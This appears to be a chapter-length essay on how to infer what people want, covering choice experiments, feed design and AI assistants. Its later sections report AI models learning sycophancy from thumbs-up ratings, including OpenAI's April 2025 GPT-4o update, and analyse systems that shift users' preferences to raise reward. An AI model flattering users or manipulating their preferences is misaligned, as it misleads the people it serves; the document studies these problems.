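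Both payments and words are evidence of what people care about. Someone who says she would give $40 to protect a forest and then gives $20 may care about the forest as much as she said, but have realised when she had to pay that she also cares about the gas bill. Her payment is better evidence of how she trades one thing against another. Her answer still shows that the forest matters to her, which would not be clear from her payment if she gave nothing because money was short that month. Ana's remark at lunch that she would gladly give up the videos is like the promise of $40, because she doesn't have to give anything up when she says it.

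### Answers that other people might hear

Some misreporting has a social cause, as when people overstate how often they go to church. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. He argued that this can make an unpopular government look secure. Each citizen hides her dislike because everyone else seems content, and once a few people speak up, support for the government may collapse with little warning.

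Kuran's idea assumes that people have a private preference to hide, so where he is right, the psychologists who think people construct their answers on the spot are wrong. Researchers can look for the hidden preference by making it impossible to tell what any one person answered. In the randomised response method, each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she says "yes" whatever the truth is, and if it lands tails, she answers honestly. Suppose 65% of a large group say "yes". If p is the share for whom the honest answer is "yes", then

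0.5 + 0.5 × p = 0.65, so p = 0.3

Saying "yes" doesn't amount to an admission, because the coin flip may have determined the answer. In a related method, researchers give half the group a list of four harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, then ask each person only how many are true of them. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, the sensitive statement is true of about 30% of people.

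The coin protects people's privacy, but the survey in this example then needs more than four times as many people to be as precise as one that gets honest direct answers. The method also depends on people following the instructions, which someone afraid to say "yes" may not do.

A more basic reason both methods are useless to Ana's assistant is that they describe groups and hide individuals. A developer could use them to estimate how many parents secretly want more time away from their children, but not to find out whether Ana is one of them. Haghani and colleagues list other remedies that would work for one person, such as an oath to answer honestly, more time to think, or indirect questions. For example, an assistant could ask Ana what a friend in her position would want, but she might take the question literally and describe her friend's wishes instead of her own.

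### Predicting gambles from words and from choices

In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, an AI agent correctly predicted 74% of people's later choices from 13 earlier ones and 71% from their written instructions. An agent that knew nothing about the person predicted 65%, so the earlier choices added nine percentage points and the instructions added six.

| Type of lottery pair | Correct from earlier choices | Correct from instructions |
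|---|---|---|
| Easy: one lottery is plainly better | 99% | 95% |
| Hard: complicated or close in value | 69% | 66% |
| Designed to produce reversals | 70% | 66% |

Two earlier choices did as well as the instructions only if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs designed to produce reversals. After two easy choices, the agent reached only 68%, because nearly everyone answers the easy pairs the same way.

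A simplified example shows what a reversal is. Someone can have $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $40. In another pair, she can have a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40, so both chances are a quarter of what they were. If u is her utility function, with u(0) = 0, and she takes the sure $30, then

u(30) > 0.8 × u(40), so 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40)

She should therefore take the 25% chance of $30 as well, but many people switch to the $40. Three-quarters of the participants broke this rule or a similar one at least once in four opportunities. (Whether they would want to correct such choices is another matter, which other experimenters have studied.)

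People who reversed more often were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. Each reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 points for the agent that had their instructions and 2.6 points for the one that had their choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have richer preferences, which are harder to put into words. Or they may have kept making the same mistake. The agent would learn the mistake from their past choices, but they might leave it out of their instructions because they didn't endorse it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since it scored both agents by what people chose next.

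For the same reason, the result can't show that choices reflect what people care about better than words do. Ellis and Huang warn that people's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or the wish to look good makes their words differ from their behaviour.

The AI-written instructions that did as well as the choices averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the instructions people wrote themselves. The AI wrote its version after studying all 13 of the person's choices, so the result shows that words can express a pattern of choices, but not whether the person knew the pattern. People could also see their own earlier choices as they wrote. When they picked which agent should act for them, they did not do reliably better than chance (56% correct where the pick made a difference).

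Ellis and Huang also gave agents both kinds of evidence, which led to different predictions in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute this difference to how the two companies train their models. Newer models have replaced both, but two assistants with the same log and the same instructions from Ana could still treat her differently at midnight because of a decision their developers made, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about what people really want.

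### How much stability, and where

People seem to have fairly stable rankings of familiar things that clearly differ. Nearly everyone took the better of two easy lotteries, and the order of the keyboard and the trackball stayed the same despite a threefold change in their prices. This consistency may come partly from shared knowledge rather than personal taste, since the students in the wine experiment knew which bottle had the higher rating. The amounts people name are much less stable, and move with any hint that looks informative. When two options are nearly equal, people may have hardly any preference between them. People's explanations of their choices deserve the least trust, at least when the choices don't matter to them.

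None of this is good evidence about preferences that last for months. Ellis and Huang's experiment took 27 minutes on average, and the dice experiment took about 75. They test whether a preference lasts from one task to the next, and an answer someone constructed in the first five minutes could easily last that long.

None of these experiments tested a choice between sleep and a phone. Ana's answers aren't arbitrary just because they change between noon and midnight. If she asks for an early night every noon and for her phone every midnight for a year, however the assistant words the question, she has two stable preferences that depend on the hour. If her noon answer changes whenever the assistant mentions a different number of minutes, she may have only a rough wish for more sleep. The assistant can find out which is true by asking at the same hour on different days, in different words and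 without suggesting a figure.

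## Experiments on people who see their choices break their own principles

Someone who chooses a sure $30 over a likely $40, but switches to the $40 when both chances are cut to a quarter, breaks a rule that economists call independence. The second choice is equivalent to a one in four chance of getting to make the first choice, and otherwise getting nothing. That chance is the same whichever option she prefers, so according to the rule it shouldn't affect her choice. She could reply that she likes certainty, which only the first pair offers.

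The American statistician Leonard Savage made a version of this rule central to his theory of rational choice, but he once found that his own answers to questions devised by the French economist Maurice Allais broke it. Savage changed his mind and wrote, "I have corrected an error." Allais did not think the original answers were mistaken.

Experimenters can find out what people do when a choice conflicts with a rule they want to follow, though they can't settle who was right. Wanting one's choices to obey a rule is one kind of meta-preference, and these experiments measure it more directly than anyone has measured the other kinds.

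### Letting a rule decide

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested six rules on 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They first showed each rule as a picture, with coloured circles standing for lotteries that could pay from $0 to $30. Participants decided whether to let a computer use the rule to make a later choice for them or to make that choice themselves. This decision could affect what they earned. People usually dislike handing over their choices, so accepting a rule suggests that someone wanted it.

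Some people might accept any rule an experimenter offers them. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in a reversed version of each rule. Under the reverse of transitivity, for example, someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick C over A. Participants accepted the ordinary rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10%.

They then answered 33 questions about lotteries, many of them based on earlier experiments in which people had often broken the rules. Participants who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

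Under one of the rules, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, if you pick an option from a set of three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed. Suppose a student is offered a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $7, and takes the chance of $10. When offered only the first two, she takes the chance of $6. Removing the $7 lottery changed her choice, even though it was plainly worse than the $10 one. Perhaps it had made the $10 lottery look good by comparison.

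In the last stage, the student saw the rule and both of her choices on one screen, with a note that the rule would have picked something different. She could change to $6 in the first question, change to $10 in the second, drop the rule, or leave everything as it was. Each decision on the screen could count for payment. The table shows how participants dealt with 468 conflicts of this kind, and with 124 conflicts between their choices and reversed rules they had accepted. (The remaining cases are those where people changed both, or changed their choices and still broke the rule.)

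| Rule | What it requires | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Removing an option you didn't pick changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If A over B and B over C, then A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | Same question, same answer | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Branch independence | Swapping a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 55% | 0% | 41% |
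| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options changes nothing | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Take the lottery with the better chance of winning any given amount or more | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All reversed rules | | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat whatever a person changes at this stage as her mistake, because she now knows more than when she first chose. By that standard, the mistake was usually the lottery choice. When people had accepted a reversed rule, they more often decided that the rule was the mistake.

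The conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Some participants were probably tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last. This is only weak evidence of tiredness, but in a version with more conflicts to review, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. Others may have wanted to follow the rule in general but make an exception this time. Some may not have seen the problem. Dominance was the most popular rule, accepted by 90% of participants, yet choices that broke it were corrected least often, and it is hard to believe that people knowingly preferred worse odds of winning.

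### The results for each rule

Averaging over six rules can hide large differences between them. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time and gave each person equal weight however many conflicts they had. They tested whether people changed their choices to fit an ordinary rule more often than to fit its reverse. If not, people might just like to agree with whatever rule they are shown. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the six rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

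Participants corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, the same share as for irrelevant alternatives. But we can infer little from this about whether they thought they had made a mistake, because there were almost no conflicts with the reversed rule to compare it with. Only 5% of participants had accepted that rule, and they had just seven conflicts with it.

The doubts about independence have better support. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested that rule again online with 500 people. Participants changed their lottery choices in 31% of conflicts with the rule and in 31% of conflicts with its reverse. Those who did worse on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices than to drop the ordinary rule, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. One would expect the opposite if breaking independence were a mistake that careful thinkers notice.

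Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. People again corrected their choices more often to fit the rule than to fit its reverse, but the gap was much smaller than in the original laboratory data. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its reverse, compared with 71% and 17% in the laboratory data, calculated the same way.

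The new participants may not have paid much attention. Of them, 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its reverse, so at least 29% accepted both. The experiment therefore confirms that some people regard these violations as mistakes, but it doesn't provide a good estimate of how many.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules and overlook violations of complicated ones. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about. This could explain why people left so many of those conflicts unresolved, though the particular questions may matter as much as the rules. In two of the three tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better than the others, so anyone who broke the rule probably hadn't been paying attention and could easily see what to fix.

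### Breaking a rule on purpose

People may also break a rule for a reason. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the computer draws a number from 1 to 100 and pays the amount the chosen lottery assigns to that number.

| | 18% of numbers | 20% of numbers | 42% of numbers | 20% of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
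| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30. The first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so dominance requires everyone to take the first. But if the number falls in the last column, someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and knows she could have had €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might accept the slightly lower chance of €9 and take the second lottery.

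Herweg and colleagues tested dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency on 237 people in Bonn. They left out the reversed rules, which they thought had made the ordinary rules look better, and called each rule a "choice assistant". Everyone reviewed all their choices, including people who had declined a rule or never broken it. On average, 61% accepted each rule, compared with 85% in Ohio.

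Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intended if the person ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. About a quarter of cases fitted one of these descriptions, and of those, 70% were intended and 30% were mistakes. In most other cases, the person had not broken the rule. The researchers set aside cases they couldn't classify, such as a person who still wanted the rule and still broke it.

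Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people rules in the abstract. Two studies by the economists Humphrey and Kruse, described by Herweg and colleagues, instead gave people an argument against the particular choices they had just made and let them choose again. Many people who had broken Savage's rule broke it again after reading the argument for it. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found the same in 1974 with 29 people and imaginary money. Some of these people may not have understood the argument, but Savage's supporters can no longer assume that explaining the rule will persuade people to give up these choices.

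### How much depends on the definition of a mistake

Nielsen and Rehbeck reported that most violations were mistakes, while Herweg and colleagues reported that most were intended. The results differ partly because they counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had accepted a rule before breaking it. Herweg and colleagues also included people who had declined the rule, then recalculated their results without them.

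The table gives the share of clear-cut cases in which people kept their choice and rejected the rule. For Nielsen and Rehbeck, the clear-cut cases are the conflicts in which people either dropped the rule or changed their choices to fit it.

| Rule | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, only people who first accepted the rule | Herweg and colleagues, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 42% | 13% | 45% |
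| Transitivity | 7% | 43% | 73% |
| Consistency | 0% | 45% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 63% | 91% |

Leaving out the people who had declined a rule lowers the share of violations in Bonn that were intended by about 30 percentage points for each rule. Even then, a gap of at least 36 points remains between the two experiments for transitivity, consistency and branch independence, although the zero for branch independence is based on only about 12 cases. Including everyone would make less difference in Ohio, where few people declined the rules. The people who declined them account for roughly 70 violations, and even if all of these were intended, mistakes would still outnumber intended violations by about 218 to 130.

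The rest of the gap must come from the experiments themselves. Herweg and colleagues ruled out one explanation by showing another 112 people the lotteries as plain lists, which didn't reveal when a person might feel regret. The intended shares hardly changed. Nobody broke dominance, presumably because the lists made the better lottery obvious. The other differences could still explain the gap, including the reversed rules, the choice of lotteries and the wording.

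Herweg and colleagues' definitions are also uneven, because changing nothing after breaking a rule can add to the intended violations but never to the mistakes. A participant who declined a rule, broke it and then changed nothing counts as having broken it on purpose, while one who accepted the rule but otherwise did the same counts as unclear. About seven in ten of the intended violations came from people who had declined the rule. Some of them surely rejected it, but others may have agreed with it. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, a person who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let it choose for her.

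On the other hand, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to approve a rule and then showed them that they had broken it, which puts some pressure on them to stand by what they said. I wouldn't trust either headline figure as an estimate of how often people's violations are mistakes.

### Showing people only their own answers

An experimenter can avoid that pressure by never mentioning a rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical retirement investments. The same investment appeared in several forms, such as a two-stage gamble and a single gamble with the same overall odds. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. She could keep both answers or change one or both.

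The researchers also asked about pairs of answers that already agreed, to see how often people change an answer just because someone asks about it. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, people revised 46% of the conflicting pairs and only 1.9% of the matching pairs. By the end of that session, students' answers contained 8.4% of the possible conflicts, down from 22.4%, and 5.3% of the possible violations of transitivity, down from 38.1%. No real money depended on the answers, and some students may have guessed what the researchers hoped for, but the low revision rate for matching pairs suggests they weren't changing answers at random.

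Benjamin and colleagues broke independence into six small steps, each simple enough to judge by itself. Students came to accept all but one of them. The exception compared a choice shown alone with the same choice shown next to a greyed-out picture of what could have happened but hadn't. Students who chose differently in these two situations still did so after several rounds of questions. This may help explain why people resist independence as a whole, since rejecting one step is enough to reject the rule. It also fits the idea that people care about what they might have had.

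### What an assistant could correct

Economists who purify preferences need to know which of their own choices people would reject. These experiments give some support for correcting choices that change when an irrelevant option is added, but much less for correcting choices that violate independence. The doctor who corrected her unconscious patient's answers about medical gambles was in effect making him obey independence. Many patients might refuse that correction if they were conscious.

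An economist can't work out what someone prefers just from knowing that she accepts a rule. The student with the $10 and $6 lotteries could satisfy the rule by choosing the $10 lottery both times or the $6 lottery both times. Only she can say which she prefers, and she may not have known before she was asked.

The results also count against always putting a person's principles above her particular choices. People often side with a rule they endorse over a choice that breaks it, but they sometimes drop the rule, and in over a third of the conflicts in Ohio they kept both. Armstrong's method allows a principle to matter without settling every case, because it gives a meta-preference a weight that other preferences can exceed.

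If Ana has said she doesn't want the layout of her phone to sway her, the assistant could show her that she opens the video app mainly when it is on the first screen. She would probably stand by her rule, as many people did when an irrelevant lottery had changed their choice. Her conflict between noon and midnight is different because none of these experiments tested a rule that people should want the same thing at both hours. She might reasonably say that an hour online is worth more at the end of a hard day.

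An assistant would do better to ask the questions that Benjamin and colleagues used than to lecture Ana on consistency. It could show her two of her decisions, ask whether the situations differ enough to justify different choices, and let her answer that she likes both options equally or doesn't know. It should ask about only a few conflicts at a time, and occasionally about two decisions that agree. If she changes the decisions that agree as readily as those that conflict, she is probably going along with the assistant.

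The time it asks would matter too. Benjamin and colleagues think second thoughts are most trustworthy when people are calmly considering abstract choices, and warn that people may revise a good plan for the worse as a temptation gets closer. At midnight Ana might resolve the conflict by cancelling the early night, but asking only at noon would leave out her need for an hour to herself.

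## What feeds and AI assistants learn from clicks, ratings and requests

Few of the systems Ana uses will ask her careful questions at both noon and midnight. Her video feed learns from what she watches, and developers trained her AI assistant partly on which answers people liked. Some recommendation systems used to learn from users' ratings, but *Recognising the importance of preference change* reports that designers have largely dropped them because they are worse at predicting behaviour. That is a good reason only if the aim is to predict behaviour. A feed with that aim succeeds whenever it predicts the next video Ana will watch, even if she is unhappy with how she spent her evening.

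### More viewing, less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company could make its users worse off in this way even if it cared only about their welfare. They imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host thinks the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

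Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets a value v from each video until she has had enough, and after each one there is a probability q that she still wants more. Each video also costs her W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. Once she has had enough she would like to leave, but each video has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, who starts the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average, the number of videos she watches is

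T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

where the first term counts the videos she wanted and the second those she didn't. Her average benefit, as the reflective self judges it, is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If this would be negative, she stays away from the platform altogether.

Suppose each video is worth 2 to Ana while she still wants it, her time is worth 1, and q is 0.8. She then wants five videos on an average evening.

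| Feed | Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos watched | Benefit to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Still more moreish | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will put up with | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Beyond that | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, but with videos that interest her for longer (q = 0.875) | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A company that can see only how much she watches will think its changes are working until she deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that keeps people watching longest gives them no benefit. She also watches eight videos on each of two feeds, although one is worth four times as much to her as the other. Neither the company nor an assistant that reordered her feed using only her viewing history could tell those two feeds apart.

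Moreish videos, which make people want to keep watching, are often more enjoyable too. When they are, viewing and benefit rise together up to a point, beyond which more viewing no longer means more benefit. Removing everything that appeals to people's impulses would therefore be a mistake.

The model rests on the normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. That assumption doesn't fit the Friday night when Ana watches silly videos and doesn't mind. But the warning about viewing time depends only on a weaker claim, that people sometimes keep watching after they have stopped getting anything out of it.

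### What Twitter users said about their timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's feed showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, retweet, linger and so on. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

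The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
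| Reader wants to see such tweets: political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets than when the newest came first. By that measure, people preferred the algorithm's choices, but when asked, they liked them hardly any better overall and liked the political ones less. Most of these differences are modest, and they come from one site at one time, with participants who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. But the survey covered the same people and the same tweets, so differences in whom people follow can't explain the results.

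Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had judged. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, hostility fell almost entirely because the timeline had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Partisanship fell mainly because the timeline included fewer tweets from the reader's opponents.

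A feed built from a reader's answers about single tweets might therefore serve her poorly if she would like to understand her opponents better. Milli and colleagues found that they could greatly reduce the hostility, without showing people more from their own side, by choosing the less hostile tweet whenever a reader liked two equally. The researchers based that rule on their own judgement of what was good for readers or society. The simulation also had few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement, so readers may never have had the chance to ask for civil tweets from the other side.

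### Paying to use a phone less

People's willingness to pay can also show that they want to behave differently. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their use of social media and web browsers. Some could also use the app to set daily limits, which took effect the next day and which they usually couldn't override immediately. Setting a limit was optional, but 89% of them did. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and on average they would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

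Someone who just wants to use her phone less can put it down. She has a reason to pay for a limit only if she expects to want the phone later and doesn't want to act on that desire. These payments are therefore unusually good evidence of a meta-preference about which desire to act on. They don't show that people wanted the desire itself to fade, as Ana does.

In another part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues spent three weeks paying some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments stopped it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group. This suggests that the desire partly depends on habit and weakens when people act on it less. A lock might therefore weaken Ana's desire as well as get her to bed, although most of the effect had worn off after six weeks.

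Using a model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate assumes that the right amount of use is what people would choose in advance, so it favours what Ana wants at noon over what she wants at midnight. Individual estimates were under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said at the start that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

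The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and helped them set limits that matched their own ideals, which probably made the limits more effective. But *Digital Addiction* (2022), the researchers' original article, reports that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so the amount they would pay for limits may understate the problem.

Participants in both groups reported less compulsive phone use, such as losing sleep to their phones or using them for longer than they meant to. The limits helped people do what they had said they wanted, but over a few weeks neither the limits nor the payments had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

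### Using something you wish did not exist

A person may wish a platform didn't exist even if she has no trouble controlling her use of it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Their answers could lead to real payments, and the amounts depended on who else would leave.

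| Who leaves for four weeks | Average for TikTok users | Average for Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, while others on campus are also asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| The student and everyone else taking part on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The last row suggests that the average user would be better off if nobody nearby had these platforms, though an economist who saw only the first row would conclude that students benefit a good deal from both. Users who would prefer a world without the platforms most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. Only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without the Maps app, so they weren't simply gloomy about technology.

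The share of users who feel trapped is less certain. By the payment measure, 60% of TikTok users would rather have the whole campus go without it, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. The payment measure covered only four weeks on one campus, but that doesn't explain why it gave the higher figure for TikTok and the lower one for Instagram.

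Most of these students may not have wanted to change their own desires. A student may want to be where her friends are, approve of that desire, and wish her friends were somewhere else. Her use of Instagram reflects the options she has, as Ana's late nights might if Ana has no free time before eleven. If the student told an assistant she wished Instagram didn't exist, and it blocked the app only on her phone, she would lose touch with her friends without getting what she wished for.

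### Approval as a reward

Users can tell an AI assistant what they want in words, which a feed seldom allows. But some of the rewards in the assistant's training come from people's ratings. A rating given straight after an answer records how someone feels at that moment, when it is pleasant to hear that you were right. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an assistant's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.

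Suppose Ana asks whether she was right to cancel on her sister at the last minute, and the assistant could give a frank answer or a flattering one. The developer adds a quality score to a bonus that depends on how likely she is to give a thumbs-up. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Quality | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total if a thumbs-up is worth 10 | Total if a thumbs-up is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
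| Frank | 8 | 50% | 13 | 18 |
| Flattering | 5 | 70% | 12 | 19 |

Raising the value of a thumbs-up makes flattery the better-paid answer, though neither Ana nor the developer asked for it.

OpenAI thinks something like this happened when it updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

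Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the users' response. The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also used in training. If flattery raises those ratings, a flattering model will do well in both. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, so nobody outside it can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

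### How much people reward flattery

Sycophancy was not limited to one update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases in which the community had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and Reddit users can misjudge a dispute, but that is still a high rate of disagreement in the writer's favour.

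In one experiment, reported in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a franker model. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more, were keener to use it again, and rated its answers 9% higher in quality. Some participants may have been in the right, but people usually ask for advice about a quarrel to get an outside view, and a model trained on these ratings would learn to give them less of one.

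*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) complicates the obvious conclusion that human ratings teach models to flatter. The researchers examined three datasets in which people had compared answers from AI models. They subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable answer from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. They also separated cases where agreeing was appropriate from cases where the user was wrong.

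| Collection | Who judged | All cases | User wrong about a moral or personal matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had asked the question | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public using the site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

On average, people favoured agreement only slightly, often when the user was right. Whether they rewarded agreement when the user was wrong depended heavily on the dataset. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from people using the product, so they are most like the Chatbot Arena votes. The results are therefore compatible with OpenAI's account, but they count against the idea that all human feedback rewards flattery.

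Bhattacharjee and colleagues found other sources of inappropriate agreement. Developers often have an AI model grade answers against written instructions. When the researchers trained a small model with graders told to emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect. Among values chosen at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models.

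This is awkward for Ana, whose assistant needs detailed information about her. An assistant with a record of her regrets and her long days could tell her at noon that she should go to bed early, then tell her at midnight that she has earned another hour.

Changing an assistant's tone probably won't help much. In experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had much the same effect whether its style was warm or machine-like, and whether or not people thought the answer came from a human. Removing all warmth would also be unwise. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which draws on 877 people's judgements, finds that sycophancy is associated with perceived empathy. People tended to like an assistant's excitement and dislike its fawning, and had mixed views of uncritical agreement.

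More promising remedies change what training rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a more representative group of raters, and training data balanced so that models aren't rewarded for agreeing with users who need correcting. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to give its expert testers more say, and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if users like it. That last promise means the company will sometimes overrule users' ratings because it thinks it knows what they would want from an assistant, which would have been the right decision in April 2025.

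### When the system changes what people want

Besides misreading or exploiting the preferences people already have, a feed can change what they want, then learn from the changed behaviour and push further in the same direction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. Reinforcement learning ordinarily uses a single reward function to score everything the AI does. In the paper's version, a person has a cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function R_θ. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world.

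In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob doesn't want to see them and scores each showing at −100. Once he has seen some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each showing at +100. Leaving him alone counts as 0, and the system runs for five days.

| Whose judgement counts | Score for showing him conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start, for all five days | 5 × (−100) = −500 |
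| Bob as a conspiracy theorist, for all five days | 5 × 100 = +500 |
| Bob as he is on each day | −100 + 4 × 100 = +300 |

Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best according to every reward function the person might come to have. They argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to using the last row, since each click reflects the person's preferences at that moment. Such a system does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though that means one bad day and even if nobody at the company wants this outcome.

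The arithmetic doesn't show that this is wrong. Suppose an assistant gets Ana to try early nights, which she hates at first and then comes to love. The table would be the same, but most people would say the assistant had done her a favour. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. The verdict depends on an assumption that isn't in the numbers, as it does when we infer wants from behaviour.

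A cautious developer might go by what the person wanted at the start. Bob would then be safe, and Ana's request at noon would count for more than her request at midnight. But this could also serve people badly. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that kept to his original preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

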